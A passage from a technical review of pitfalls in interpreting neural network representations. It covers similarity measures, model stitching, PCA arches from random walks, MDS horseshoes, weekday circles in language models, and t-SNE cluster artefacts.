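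$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$$

Only the product of the weights appears in this formula. Networks A and B have the same product, so they are equally robust to input noise, and robustness does not favor either network's representation. Braun and colleagues prove that good performance on new data does not determine the representation either.

Noise in the parameters, meaning the weights themselves, is different. The hidden activations multiply any error in $W_2$, and $W_2$ multiplies any error in $W_1$. With suitably scaled noise, the added error grows with

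$$\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$$

where X here holds all the inputs. A robust network has to keep both the activations and the output weights small. In the example, the best solution responds to kind and colour equally strongly, with a strength of 1 for each. The same small noise in every weight adds 56 per cent more error to network A or B than to this one. Every other equally robust network is a rotation of it, so all of them have the same distance matrix.

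At least in this setting, networks that compute the same function and are robust to parameter noise must therefore have the same representational geometry. Training that keeps the weights small also leads to a unique similarity matrix, but it may differ from the one that noise robustness produces. Two networks that do the same task under different constraints can therefore get an imperfect RSA score.

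The same distinction affects comparisons between networks that compute different functions. When Braun and colleagues let a network's weights drift without changing its outputs, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably unless both networks met one of these constraints. They also used linear regression to predict one network's activations from another's. The regression score depended mainly on how much unneeded information each network carried and only slightly on whether the two computed the same function.

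The internal representations of nonlinear networks can also change to some extent without changing the output. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST digits, then altered its activations until together they formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. In other networks, they rescaled units, duplicated them or added units that had no effect on the output. These changes preserved the function exactly but made the test error rise faster when noise was added to the weights.

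These results show which solutions are possible but don't establish which ones training produces. Braun and colleagues note that gradient descent may be more likely to reach the constrained solutions, and the networks they trained from small initial weights did have representations that reflected the task. Separately trained networks could then have similar representations partly because training tends to produce robust or economical solutions, and partly because the networks compute the same function.

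*Contravariance Theory* gives conditions under which networks have much less freedom to differ. Suppose a linear map converts one network's activations into another's at two neighbouring layers. If the task makes real use of each unit's nonlinearity, the units must match one to one. If the task requires at least m of the d units in the first network's layer, at least m/d of those d units must have a match in the second network. The paper concludes that the choice of similarity measure matters little for minimal networks on hard tasks.

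That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports for CKA. In networks that set negative values to zero, matching units can still differ in scale under the theorem, and CKA can fall substantially when they do, as it does for A and B. Large networks may also have many more units than their task requires, which would make m/d small and the guarantee weak.

### Variance and importance

PCA plots show the directions with the most variance, and CKA gives those directions extra weight. Both are easier to interpret if a network devotes more variance to features that matter more for its task. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann tested whether networks do this by training them to compute several independent features that were equally important to the task, each with its own output.

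In their simplest experiment, a small network received 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters, split by the easy feature, and no sign that the network also computed the hard one.

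The hard feature's representation was weaker, but it still controlled the network's answers about that feature. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the direction that represented the hard feature, those answers reversed and the answers about the easy feature stayed the same. Reversing the answers about the easy feature took a larger shift.

Part of the bias comes from the order of learning. Networks learn easy features first, and the variance devoted to the easy feature kept growing while the network learned the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap in variance narrowed but did not close. The rest of the bias seems to come from the number of ways to represent a hard feature. For example, a network can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on in several ways, each with its own intermediate results. When the researchers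 counted all the variance related to the four relevant inputs, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first.

Features that were rare in the training data also received less variance. In transformers, so did features that the model had to report later in its output. But the bias sometimes favours harder features. Image networks without shortcut connections favoured colour, the easiest feature, while residual networks favoured shape, the hardest, though this reversed when the images contained more objects. One common training method combined with moderate dropout produced a slight bias towards hard features. *Representation biases* (Lampinen et al., 2025) cites similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

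This bias can carry over to similarity scores. Two networks that share a dominant easy feature can have a CKA close to 1 even if the hard features they compute are unrelated.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues examined what happens when researchers discard the low-variance directions. They trained small transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep, and tested whether the models could predict which bracket should close next. A transformer finds the relevant earlier bracket through attention, which compares a vector at the current position (the query) with vectors at earlier positions (the keys).

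Friedman and colleagues simplified the keys and queries either by keeping only the strongest components from singular value decomposition (a close relative of PCA) or by replacing each vector with the centre of the nearest cluster. They then ran the network with the simplified vectors.

On familiar bracket structures, a simplified model with four dimensions reproduced nearly 100 per cent of the original model's predictions. On new structures, the original model remained almost perfect, but the simplified one often gave different answers. A version with eight dimensions also failed on some strings nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly. The strongest components captured coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but missed the finer detail that the model needed for unfamiliar strings.

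A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues simplified a model by directing all its attention to the best-matching position, the simplified version was faithful to the original on new structures but slightly more accurate on deeper nesting.

They found a similar gap in four-layer transformers that predicted the next character of computer code. The models were trained on Java, and the simplified versions matched them less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was widest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. After the researchers simplified one attention component involved in such copying, the predictions matched the original model's 75 per cent of the time on Java and as little as 61 per cent on an unfamiliar language. Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because ordinary code contains other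 clues to the right bracket.

All of these models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one part of the network at a time. They also chose the components and clusters from training data, so a wider sample might reduce the gap. Even so, researchers can use the same method to check a PCA plot directly. They can project the activations onto the plotted components, run the rest of the network and see whether its outputs change, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

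### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The researcher takes the first i layers of a front network f, adds a small trainable layer T, and continues with the layers of an end network g that come after layer j:

$$h=g_{>j}\circ T\circ f_{\le i}$$

Both networks stay frozen while T is trained. T is usually an affine map, which forms weighted sums of the activations and adds constants, so it should be too simple to solve the task by itself. If the combined network is about as accurate as the end network, the two representations are compatible.

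Unlike CKA, stitching ignores differences that a linear map can undo. To join network A to the output layer of network B, T only has to halve the first unit and double the second, and the combined network then makes no errors. A stitching score is also easier to interpret because it is an accuracy.

The result depends on what T learns to match. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, compare four targets: the true labels, the end network's outputs, its activations at the join, and, as they propose, its activations at every layer from the join to the last hidden layer. Matching outputs can be too lenient, since T may reach the right answer in an unusual way. If T matches activations only at the join, the test can be too strict because it penalises differences that would have no effect on later layers.

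Stitching can fail in much the same way as RSA did in the single-pixel experiments. Smith and colleagues (2025) found that networks relying on different visual cues could still be stitched together successfully. To follow up on this result, Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a front network on CIFAR-10 images that each contained a pixel whose colour revealed the class. This front network performed barely above chance on ordinary images. The end network had learned from ordinary photographs.

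When the researchers joined the front network to the end network at a deep layer, the combined network agreed closely with the end network on images that contained the pixel, for all four targets. By that depth, the front network has probably sorted the images into ten groups, and T only has to convert them into the ten groups that the end network uses. The high score shows that the end network can use the front network's information, but not that the end network would have obtained that information from the same part of the image.

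T can even learn a cue that neither network has used before. In another experiment, the front network had learned from a different set of images, and coloured pixels appeared only during T's training. The combined network came to depend on the pixels, and its agreement with the end network fell when the researchers swapped the pixel patterns between classes.

To fix this, Athanasiadis and colleagues train T on artificial images. They start with random noise and adjust it until the front network's activations at the join almost match those for a photograph. If the front network relies on a coloured pixel, the artificial image may need little more than that pixel. The end network, which detects cats and lorries, will respond quite differently to the artificial image and the photograph. The researchers train T using the end network's responses to the artificial images, then test the combined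 network on real ones.

With this change, agreement between the pixel network and the ordinary network quickly fell to chance as the join moved deeper. Two ordinary networks from different seeds kept more of their agreement, and a network stitched to itself kept the most. The use of unfamiliar pixels also largely disappeared. The change does not work when T learns from the true labels, because each artificial image keeps its photograph's label regardless of how the end network responds.

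Standard stitching had suggested that ordinary networks were functionally similar to networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to cause errors. With the new method, the two kinds differed clearly, and agreement was highest between pairs of resistant networks.

A low score under the new method does not prove that two networks use different cues on real images. Ordinary networks can respond to artificial images in idiosyncratic ways, and the method counts these differences even if no photograph would reveal them. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an independent standard of functional similarity to check the scores against. Their experiments cover only image classifiers.

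## Arches and circles in PCA and MDS plots

PCA and MDS plots of a network's weights or activations often show points along a smooth arch or circle. These shapes are not necessarily discoveries about the network, even though neither method is designed to draw curves. A random process also produces an arch if each point lies close to the one before it, and a circle can appear whenever the similarity between two items depends only on how far apart they are in a repeating order.

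### The principal components of a random walk

In a random walk, each point is the previous point plus a random step. In thousands of dimensions, two random steps are almost always nearly at right angles, which is enough to produce an arch. We can see why with a walk along three edges of a cube, each at right angles to the others, from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). PCA places these four corners as follows.

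| Corner | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Second | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| Third | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Fourth | −0.85 | 0.35 |

The points form a symmetrical arch that accounts for 88 per cent of the variance. By Pythagoras' theorem, a path of m steps of length 1, all at right angles to one another, ends √m from its start. The first and last corners are three steps apart, so the distance between them is √3, or about 1.73. A straight path of the same length would put them 3 apart, so this path has to bend.

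In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) worked out the principal components of a long random walk. They wanted to understand a common type of training plot, in which researchers record all of a network's weights at each step and plot the path along its first two principal components.

If all n steps have the same length and are at right angles, the inner product of two points is the number of steps they share. The inverse of this matrix has a simple form. Away from the ends, it doubles the value at each time and subtracts the values just before and just after. Applied to a cosine wave with k half-cycles, it returns the same wave multiplied by 2[1 − cos(πk/n)]. The waves are therefore the principal components, and each eigenvalue is the inverse of that multiplier:

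$$\lambda_k=\frac{1}{2\left[1-\cos(\pi k/n)\right]}\approx\frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2}$$

The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so component k explains a share of 6/(π²k²).

| Component | Shape over time | Share of variance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | half a cycle | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| 2 | one cycle | 15.2% | 76.0% |
| 3 | one and a half cycles | 6.8% | 82.7% |
| 4 | two cycles | 3.8% | 86.5% |

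The first 12 components explain about 95 per cent of the variance. A walk that spreads evenly over thousands of dimensions can therefore look almost two-dimensional. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the formula.

The plots are smooth because the coordinate along each axis follows a cosine wave. Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Plotting the third against the first gives an S-shape, and the third against the second gives a curve that crosses itself. These Lissajous curves appear for any distribution of steps with zero mean and finite variance, as long as the steps can vary in many more directions than there are steps.

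Short sequences behave similarly. In a network with shortcut connections, each layer's output is the previous output plus a change. If the changes across 12 layers were equally large and at right angles to one another, the first two principal components of one input's path would explain 77 per cent of the variance, and the layers would lie along an arch.

### Random walks and real training

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared their formula with two training runs, one of a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and one of ResNet-50-v2 on ImageNet for 150,000 steps. ResNet-50-v2 is an image network with about 25 million weights, too many for PCA to be feasible, so they first projected the weights onto 30,000 random directions.

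Plots from the middle of ResNet's training looked almost identical to those of a random walk. The eigenvalues also matched, except that the first was larger than a random walk's, especially at the end of training. In the plot of the first two components, the ends of the parabola turned slightly outward. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein infer that the weights moved in a consistent direction over long stretches of training.

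The excess in the first component is more informative than the arch, because a random walk would also have produced an arch. The network's 71 per cent accuracy on validation images shows that training was not aimless, but the plot alone cannot distinguish useful learning from drift.

The linear classifier fitted the random walk less well. Early in training, its path was more directed than a random walk. By the middle, the variance was more evenly spread over all components except the first. To explain such flattening, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied a walk with a pull towards a minimum, where each step also moves the point a fraction α of the way back. A walk that starts at the minimum first drifts away like an ordinary random walk. The pull balances the drift once the distance reaches

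$$r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha(2-\alpha)}}$$

in units of the typical step length. After that, the walk wanders over a sphere of this radius, and the arch gradually breaks up. Over 1,000 steps, the curves were almost the same as a random walk's when α was 0.0001 and unrecognisable when α was 0.1. If the pull is weak in only a few directions, those directions eventually dominate the plot, so the arch can persist even when most of the weights have settled.

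### The horseshoe in MDS

MDS can produce a similar curve from data that lie along a single line. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) found one in the voting records of the United States House of Representatives. The study used 401 members who had voted on at least 90 per cent of the roll calls in 2005, and defined the distance between two members as the share of 669 votes on which they disagreed.

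They regarded short distances as more reliable than long ones, so they replaced each distance d with

$$P=1-e^{-d}$$

This shortens a distance of 1 to 0.63, but a distance of 0.1 only to 0.095. A three-dimensional MDS plot then showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

To explain the shape, Diaconis and colleagues analysed members spaced evenly along a left–right line. MDS reproduces the line when given the exact distances, but with the shortened distances, the first two axes are approximately a sine and a cosine of position on the line, which together form a horseshoe. The ends curl inward slightly, so the most extreme members don't have the most extreme values on the first axis. This also happened with the voting data.

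The curve does not depend on that formula. Diaconis and colleagues note that much of the analysis also holds for the original distances, and that PCA on the votes gives a similar picture. This follows from their model of voting, in which each bill divides the line at one point, with everyone on one side voting yes and everyone on the other voting no. Moving from left to right therefore changes one vote after another, each in its own dimension, as the walk on the cube changes one coordinate after another.

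In the model, the order of members along the horseshoe is their true left–right order, and in the data it mostly agreed with two independent ratings of how liberal each member was. The second axis comes from the same left–right position as the first in the model, so it is not a second political dimension, though a reader could easily interpret it as a contrast between moderates and extremists.

The MDS order and the ratings differed for some relatively liberal Republicans. Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht each took the liberal position on three of the 20 votes in one rating, but never on the same vote. The rating gave them equal scores, while MDS ranked them 248th and 373rd. The gap in rank reflected a real difference in how they voted, which the rating did not show.

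Ecologists, archaeologists and psychologists have all found horseshoes in plots of data with one underlying gradient, such as altitude or distance from water. Maps of a network's layers or training checkpoints can also show this shape, because layers and checkpoints follow a single order too. For example, a distance defined as the inverse cosine of CKA cannot exceed 90 degrees. Neighbouring layers may be a few degrees apart, but distances between remote layers level off near that limit, so a steady progression can appear as an arch.

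### Phantom oscillations

*Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) shows that PCA finds oscillating components in signals that are smooth in time or space, or that have the same shape but start at different times, even when none of the signals oscillates. Dyer and Kording discuss this result in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023).

If each unit of a recurrent network produces one brief pulse, and the pulses differ only in their delay, the similarity between the network's states at two moments depends mainly on the time between them. The components of this similarity matrix are waves, approximately in a short recording and exactly when the sequence wraps around. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives the corresponding result for physical systems on a grid when their statistics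 stay the same after any shift. The components correspond to waves that fit the grid, and their eigenvalues come from the Fourier transform of the sampled states.

Waves of the same frequency come in pairs, a sine and a cosine, with about the same variance. Plotting one against the other gives a circle, which can look like a rotation in the network's activity. Dyer and Kording cite evidence that jPCA, one of the methods designed to detect rotations, can find them where none exist.

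Principal components also do not identify the process that produced them. Dyer and Kording show that a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur can all have the same principal components. They note that more flexible methods can capture structure that PCA misses, but can also overfit and may be harder to interpret.

### Weekdays and months in language models

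Networks do use some circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) found circles of days of the week and months in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results with PCA. In some of these plots, the days or months appeared in calendar order around a circle.

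A plot that shows the days of the week in order around a circle is, on its own, weak evidence that a model computes with that circle, because similarity between neighbouring days can be enough to produce the pattern. Suppose that the inner product of a day's representation with itself is 1, with each neighbouring day's 0.5, and with every other day's 0, counting Sunday and Monday as neighbours. After centring, the first two principal components place the seven days evenly around a circle, in order, and explain 65 per cent of the variance.

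Word statistics could supply that ingredient. If two months appear near each other in text at a rate that depends only on the gap between them, and this rate is highest for neighbouring months, a model whose representations reflect these rates will tend to arrange the months in a circle. Years do not repeat, so by the same reasoning they will tend to form an arch. The model would have learned this circle, so it would not be an artefact, but the model might never use it to count days or months.

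Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". A correct answer requires modular arithmetic, in which counting starts again after the seventh day or the twelfth month.

| Model | Correct answers, weekdays | Correct answers, months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

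Guessing would give about 7 correct answers for weekdays and 12 for months. GPT-2 therefore could not do either task, even though it had circles for both. A circle in a plot does not guarantee that the model can use it for arithmetic.

For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues took the activation vector at the word for the starting day or month, replaced its position on the circle with that of another day or month, and set the rest of the vector to its average. They then compared the model's scores for the original answer and for the answer that the new starting point required. In early layers, the intervention shifted the scores towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector did.

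This is much stronger evidence than the plot, because the change affected the answers in the way expected from the circle. The evidence covers only these prompts and layers, so it does not show that the models use the circles whenever they mention a date. Using a circle also does not ensure a correct answer, as both larger models got about two-fifths of the weekday questions wrong.

### Maps of many networks

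Two-dimensional maps of whole networks have a different problem, which is that they may not represent the distances between the networks accurately. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* used MDS to map up to 2,880 networks per task, defining the distance between two networks as one minus their average correlation under SVCCA. Williams and colleagues later found problems with both this kind of distance and the reduction to two dimensions.

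Like 1 − CKA, this distance can break the triangle inequality, the rule that two networks close to a third cannot be far from each other. Suppose network P represents only whether a picture shows a cat or a car, R represents only whether the object is black or white, and Q represents both equally strongly.

| Pair | CKA | 1 − CKA | Inverse cosine of CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.71 | 0.29 | 45° |
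| Q and R | 0.71 | 0.29 | 45° |
| P and R | 0 | 1 | 90° |

No map can place P and R a distance of 1 apart if each is only 0.29 from Q. Taking the inverse cosine of each similarity gives distances that a map can show, with Q midway between P and R. Cloos and colleagues list this version as angular CKA, separately from ordinary CKA.

Williams and colleagues counted how often such violations occur in recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain and in representations from 2,000 image networks with different designs. With a distance based on average canonical correlation, 17 of the 1,128 pairs of brain regions were involved in at least one violation, as were 10,128 of 100,000 randomly chosen pairs of networks at the first layer. RSA with Spearman's correlation gave violations for 14 pairs of brain regions. They did not report a count for CKA.

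The inverse cosine matters most when many representations are nearly identical, because the two distances behave very differently for correlations close to 1. When Williams and colleagues then grouped the brain regions into a tree by similarity, the two distances produced trees that were only about 85 per cent alike.

Even a valid distance can need many dimensions to be represented accurately. Williams and colleagues measured how much MDS distorted the distance between each pair by comparing the distances before and after MDS and dividing the larger by the smaller. In two dimensions the distortion was high. With about 20 dimensions, 95 per cent of the distances between brain regions were within roughly 5 per cent of their original values, and 95 per cent of those between image networks were within roughly 10 per cent.

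Their remedy is to run MDS with about 20 dimensions, use all 20 for any calculation, and apply PCA only for plotting. For the brain regions, the resulting plot looked noticeably different from one made by running MDS directly in two dimensions. Related regions were close together, and the first component separated the cortex from deeper areas. The plot still omits 18 dimensions, but this no longer affects the analysis, and the researcher can state how much variance is missing.

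The main finding from the maps of recurrent networks still holds despite the distortion, because the differences between architectures were also visible in the original distance matrix. Conclusions that rely only on the two-dimensional plots, such as which of two groups is closer to a third, are less reliable.

### Controls for curves and maps

A good control for a path through training is a random walk with the same number of points and the same step lengths but random directions. The researcher runs PCA on both and compares the plots and the variance explained by each component. Real structure should appear as a difference from the control, such as the large first component in ResNet's training. Two components that explain 76 per cent of a long path's variance are not evidence of simple dynamics, because a random walk gives the same figure. Even a real difference does not prove that the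 network relies on a component, because the variance a component explains is a poor guide to its importance.

For smooth signals, the control should be noise with the same smoothness. It can be made by keeping the strength of each frequency in a unit's signal and randomising the phases, which determine where each wave starts. Ordinary shuffling does not work. Shuffling the time points in the same way for every unit only reorders the values of the principal components. Shuffling each unit separately destroys the smoothness, so the control lacks the phantom oscillations and those in the data look significant.

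A circle found by fitting should also be tested on whether it predicts the positions of held-out examples. If the representations of the seven weekdays are linearly independent, some linear map will place them exactly on a circle in any order. An intervention on the circle needs a control, such as an equally large change in a random plane, to show that the model's answers depend on the circle and not just on the size of the change.

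An MDS map should come with a measure of how much it distorts individual distances, because a good overall fit can hide large local errors. The PCA plot of the cube explains 88 per cent of the variance and shows the first and last corners almost exactly the right distance apart, but it shortens the middle edge by 29 per cent. In a map of networks, an error of that size could make two separate groups look like one, so it is safer to confirm any grouping in the original distance matrix.

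## Clusters in t-SNE plots

MDS can merge separate groups, and t-SNE can leave a wide gap between groups that barely differ. The width of a gap in a t-SNE plot is a poor guide to how far apart the groups are in the data, but readers tend to treat wide gaps as evidence of distinct categories.

### How t-SNE places the points

The neighbour probabilities that t-SNE computes from the distances are called affinities. The affinity of input i for input j is

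$$P_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ determines how quickly affinity falls with distance. The user sets it indirectly by choosing the perplexity, ρ, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. For each input, the algorithm finds the width at which the entropy of the affinities, in bits, equals $\log_2\rho$. Affinities spread evenly over 30 neighbours, for example, have a perplexity of 30. Inputs in sparse regions get a larger width than inputs in dense ones, so a loose cluster and a tight one can appear the same size in the plot.

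The algorithm then averages the two directions, so that each pair of inputs has a single affinity and all the affinities add up to 1:

$$P_{ij}=\frac{P_{j|i}+P_{i|j}}{2n}$$

Affinities between the plotted points $y_i$ follow a different formula:

$$Q_{ij}=\frac{\left(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}\left(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}$$

This function has a heavy tail, meaning it falls slowly at long distances. It drops to one hundredth of its maximum at a distance of about 10, whereas a Gaussian of width 1 does so at about 3. A moderate difference in affinity therefore becomes a wide gap in the plot.

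t-SNE arranges the points to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of affinities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i\ne j}P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

Placing close neighbours far apart increases this sum much more than placing distant inputs close together. Gradient descent reduces the sum by moving the points in small steps. Two points attract each other if their P is larger than their Q and repel each other if it is smaller. Implementations usually multiply every P by a factor greater than 1 for the first 50 to 250 steps. This early exaggeration strengthens the attraction, so neighbours gather into groups before the groups spread out. The sum has many local minima, so the final plot also depends on the starting positions.

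### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, trace much of t-SNE's behaviour to the fact that its input affinities stay the same when a constant $C$ is added to every squared distance. Adding $C$ multiplies every exponential in the affinity formula by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

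Suppose an input has two neighbours at squared distances of 1 and 9, and $2\sigma_i^2$ is 8. The exponentials are 0.88 and 0.32, which gives affinities of 0.73 and 0.27. Adding 100 to both squared distances divides both exponentials by about 270,000, so the affinities don't change. The second neighbour goes from 3 times as far away as the first to 1.04 times as far away, but the t-SNE plot stays the same.

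Activations can differ in this way. If each input had a unit that responded only to that input, with an activation of √50, any two inputs would differ in two such units, which would add 100 to their squared distance. Independent noise has almost the same effect. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 5,000 units adds about 100 to every squared distance, give or take 2.

Multiplying all distances by a constant doesn't change the plot either, because the widths scale in proportion. A researcher can combine the two operations to make all the distances in a dataset as nearly equal as desired without changing its t-SNE plot.

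Bergam and colleagues measure the strength of clusters with the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is the average over all points of

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score of 1 means perfect separation and a score near 0 means hardly any. In the four-picture example, network A's cats and cars score 0.53. Adding 100 to every squared distance lowers the score to 0.06.

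The main theorem covers any dataset divided into clusters of at least two points. For any fraction ε, there is a second dataset whose silhouette score is ε times the original's, and the two datasets have the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity. Even a plot with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0.

To show this on real data, Bergam and colleagues took gene-activity measurements from 2,638 blood cells, reduced to 50 dimensions. They shrank the squared distances between cells, added a constant, and used classical MDS to construct points with the new distances. The t-SNE plots of the real cells and this "impostor" were hard to tell apart, but heatmaps of the distances showed much weaker clusters in the impostor.

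The added constant preserves the order of the distances, so every cell keeps the same nearest neighbours. The impostor's clusters are therefore real but weak. An mKNN comparison of the two datasets would give a perfect score of 1. With a large enough constant, CKA would fall towards $\sqrt{\gamma/(n-1)}$, where γ is the participation ratio of the original data. This limit is at most 0.14 here, almost the same as the limit for strong noise.

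Bergam and colleagues also sampled points from two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the distances became more nearly equal, but the plots hardly changed. Ignoring the constant is useful if the extra dimensions contain only noise, because t-SNE then recovers clusters that the raw distances obscure. If the extra dimensions contain real differences between individual inputs, the plot exaggerates how distinct the clusters are. Readers need other evidence to tell which case applies, because the plot looks the same in both.

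Researchers often run PCA before t-SNE, which makes the invariance inexact. In tests on two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, datasets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar plots.

### Small changes with large effects

Nearly identical datasets can also produce completely different plots. Bergam and colleagues prove that any two plots t-SNE can produce for n points, however different, can come from two datasets whose corresponding squared distances differ by less than any chosen percentage. This follows from the same invariance, because a researcher can shift and rescale the squared distances in both datasets until they are all nearly equal.

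One experiment started with 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the squared distances by about 1 per cent. Different changes produced very different t-SNE plots. Distances between points in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, as in the two-cube experiment. But the changes to the 200 points were chosen for their effect on the plots, so this experiment does not show how often ordinary noise produces false clusters.

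Adding a single point can hide real clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters cleanly. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the separation disappeared. PCA showed two clusters both times. t-SNE gave the same result with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

The added point has this effect because the centre of a high-dimensional cluster is closer to its points than they are to one another. With a variance of 1 in each of 2,000 dimensions, two points in a cluster are typically about 63 apart and 45 from its centre. If the clusters are not too far apart, a point at the overall mean is the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. The perplexity rule then gives it a large share of their affinity. If 400 points are all equally far apart and a new point is closer to each of them, it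 receives about 55 per cent of each point's affinity at a perplexity of 30 and about 34 per cent at a perplexity of 100.

Bergam and colleagues prove that, at a perplexity of 1, a dataset with a silhouette score of 0.42 and one with no clusters have the same possible t-SNE plots once a single point is added to each. At this perplexity, the added point receives all the affinity. The proof does not cover ordinary perplexities, where the evidence comes from experiments.

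One of these experiments used the language model RoBERTa's representations of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 artificial points, each an average of several positions in the data, roughly halved the silhouette score of the plotted articles. An attacker could distort a plot this way deliberately, but a researcher might also do it by accident, for example by adding the mean activation as a reference point.

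### Hidden outliers

t-SNE tends to absorb far outliers into the rest of the data. Each input's affinities for the others add up to 1, however remote the input is. The algorithm is designed to reproduce these affinities in the plot, so it places even an extreme outlier near some of the other points.

Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by the gap between it and the other points, divided by the diameter of the rest of the data (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). They prove that for large datasets, this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27 in any finished t-SNE plot, whatever the input. In their experiments, the ratio was seldom above 0.2.

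They also plotted 5,050 records of financial activity, including 50 fraudulent ones that were outliers in the original data. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. Adding 1,100 far outliers to the BBC articles did not weaken the topic clusters. t-SNE is therefore useful to a researcher who wants to ignore outliers, but it is a poor tool for finding inputs with huge activations, such as the dominant images that produce blocks in CKA heatmaps.

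UMAP had similar faults in the same tests, though a single added point affected it less.

| Test | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells and their impostor | almost identical plots | same clusters in different positions |
| 200 points at almost equal distances | very different plots | very different plots |
| One point added at the mean | clusters disappear | smaller effect, though several points can change the clusters' shapes |
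| Far outliers | usually at the edge of a cluster | often deep inside a cluster |

These are experiments on a few datasets. The theorems apply only to t-SNE.

### Proofs that real clusters appear

Earlier theorems explain why t-SNE often works. In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved that t-SNE recovers well-separated clusters. They analysed the early exaggeration phase and related it to spectral clustering, which finds groups in a graph of similarities.

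Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved a similar result, that every true cluster is visible by the end of early exaggeration. The clusters must be roughly spherical and well separated, and each must contain at least a tenth of the average number of points per cluster. The number of clusters must also be much smaller than $n^{1/5}$. For 10,000 inputs, $n^{1/5}$ is about 6, so the theorem does not guarantee that t-SNE will separate even the ten classes of CIFAR-10, although it may still do so.

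These results describe how a plot will look when the data have strong clusters. Readers of a plot have to reason in the other direction, from visible clusters to the data, and the impostor datasets show that this inference can fail. The absence of clusters in a plot is not conclusive either. Bergam and colleagues cite Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), who found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show even after reasonable tuning. Those datasets did not meet the theorem's conditions.

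### The dispute over two-dimensional plots

Biologists who study gene activity in single cells rely heavily on t-SNE and UMAP, and have argued the most about what the plots are for. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argue that the plots are counter-productive for exploring data. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after plotting. The average Jaccard distance was consistently above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than about 14 shared neighbours. When they ranked cell types by distance from one another, the rankings in the plots correlated with the original ones at 0.4 or less.

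Some distortion is unavoidable. Chari and Pachter calculate from a standard theorem that preserving all the distances among 10,000 cells to within 20 per cent would take at least 1,842 dimensions. To show how arbitrary such plots can be, they built Picasso, a neural network that fits any dataset into a chosen outline, such as an elephant. The elephant plot preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

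Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but objected that both measure distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. They added measures of neighbourhoods and clusters:

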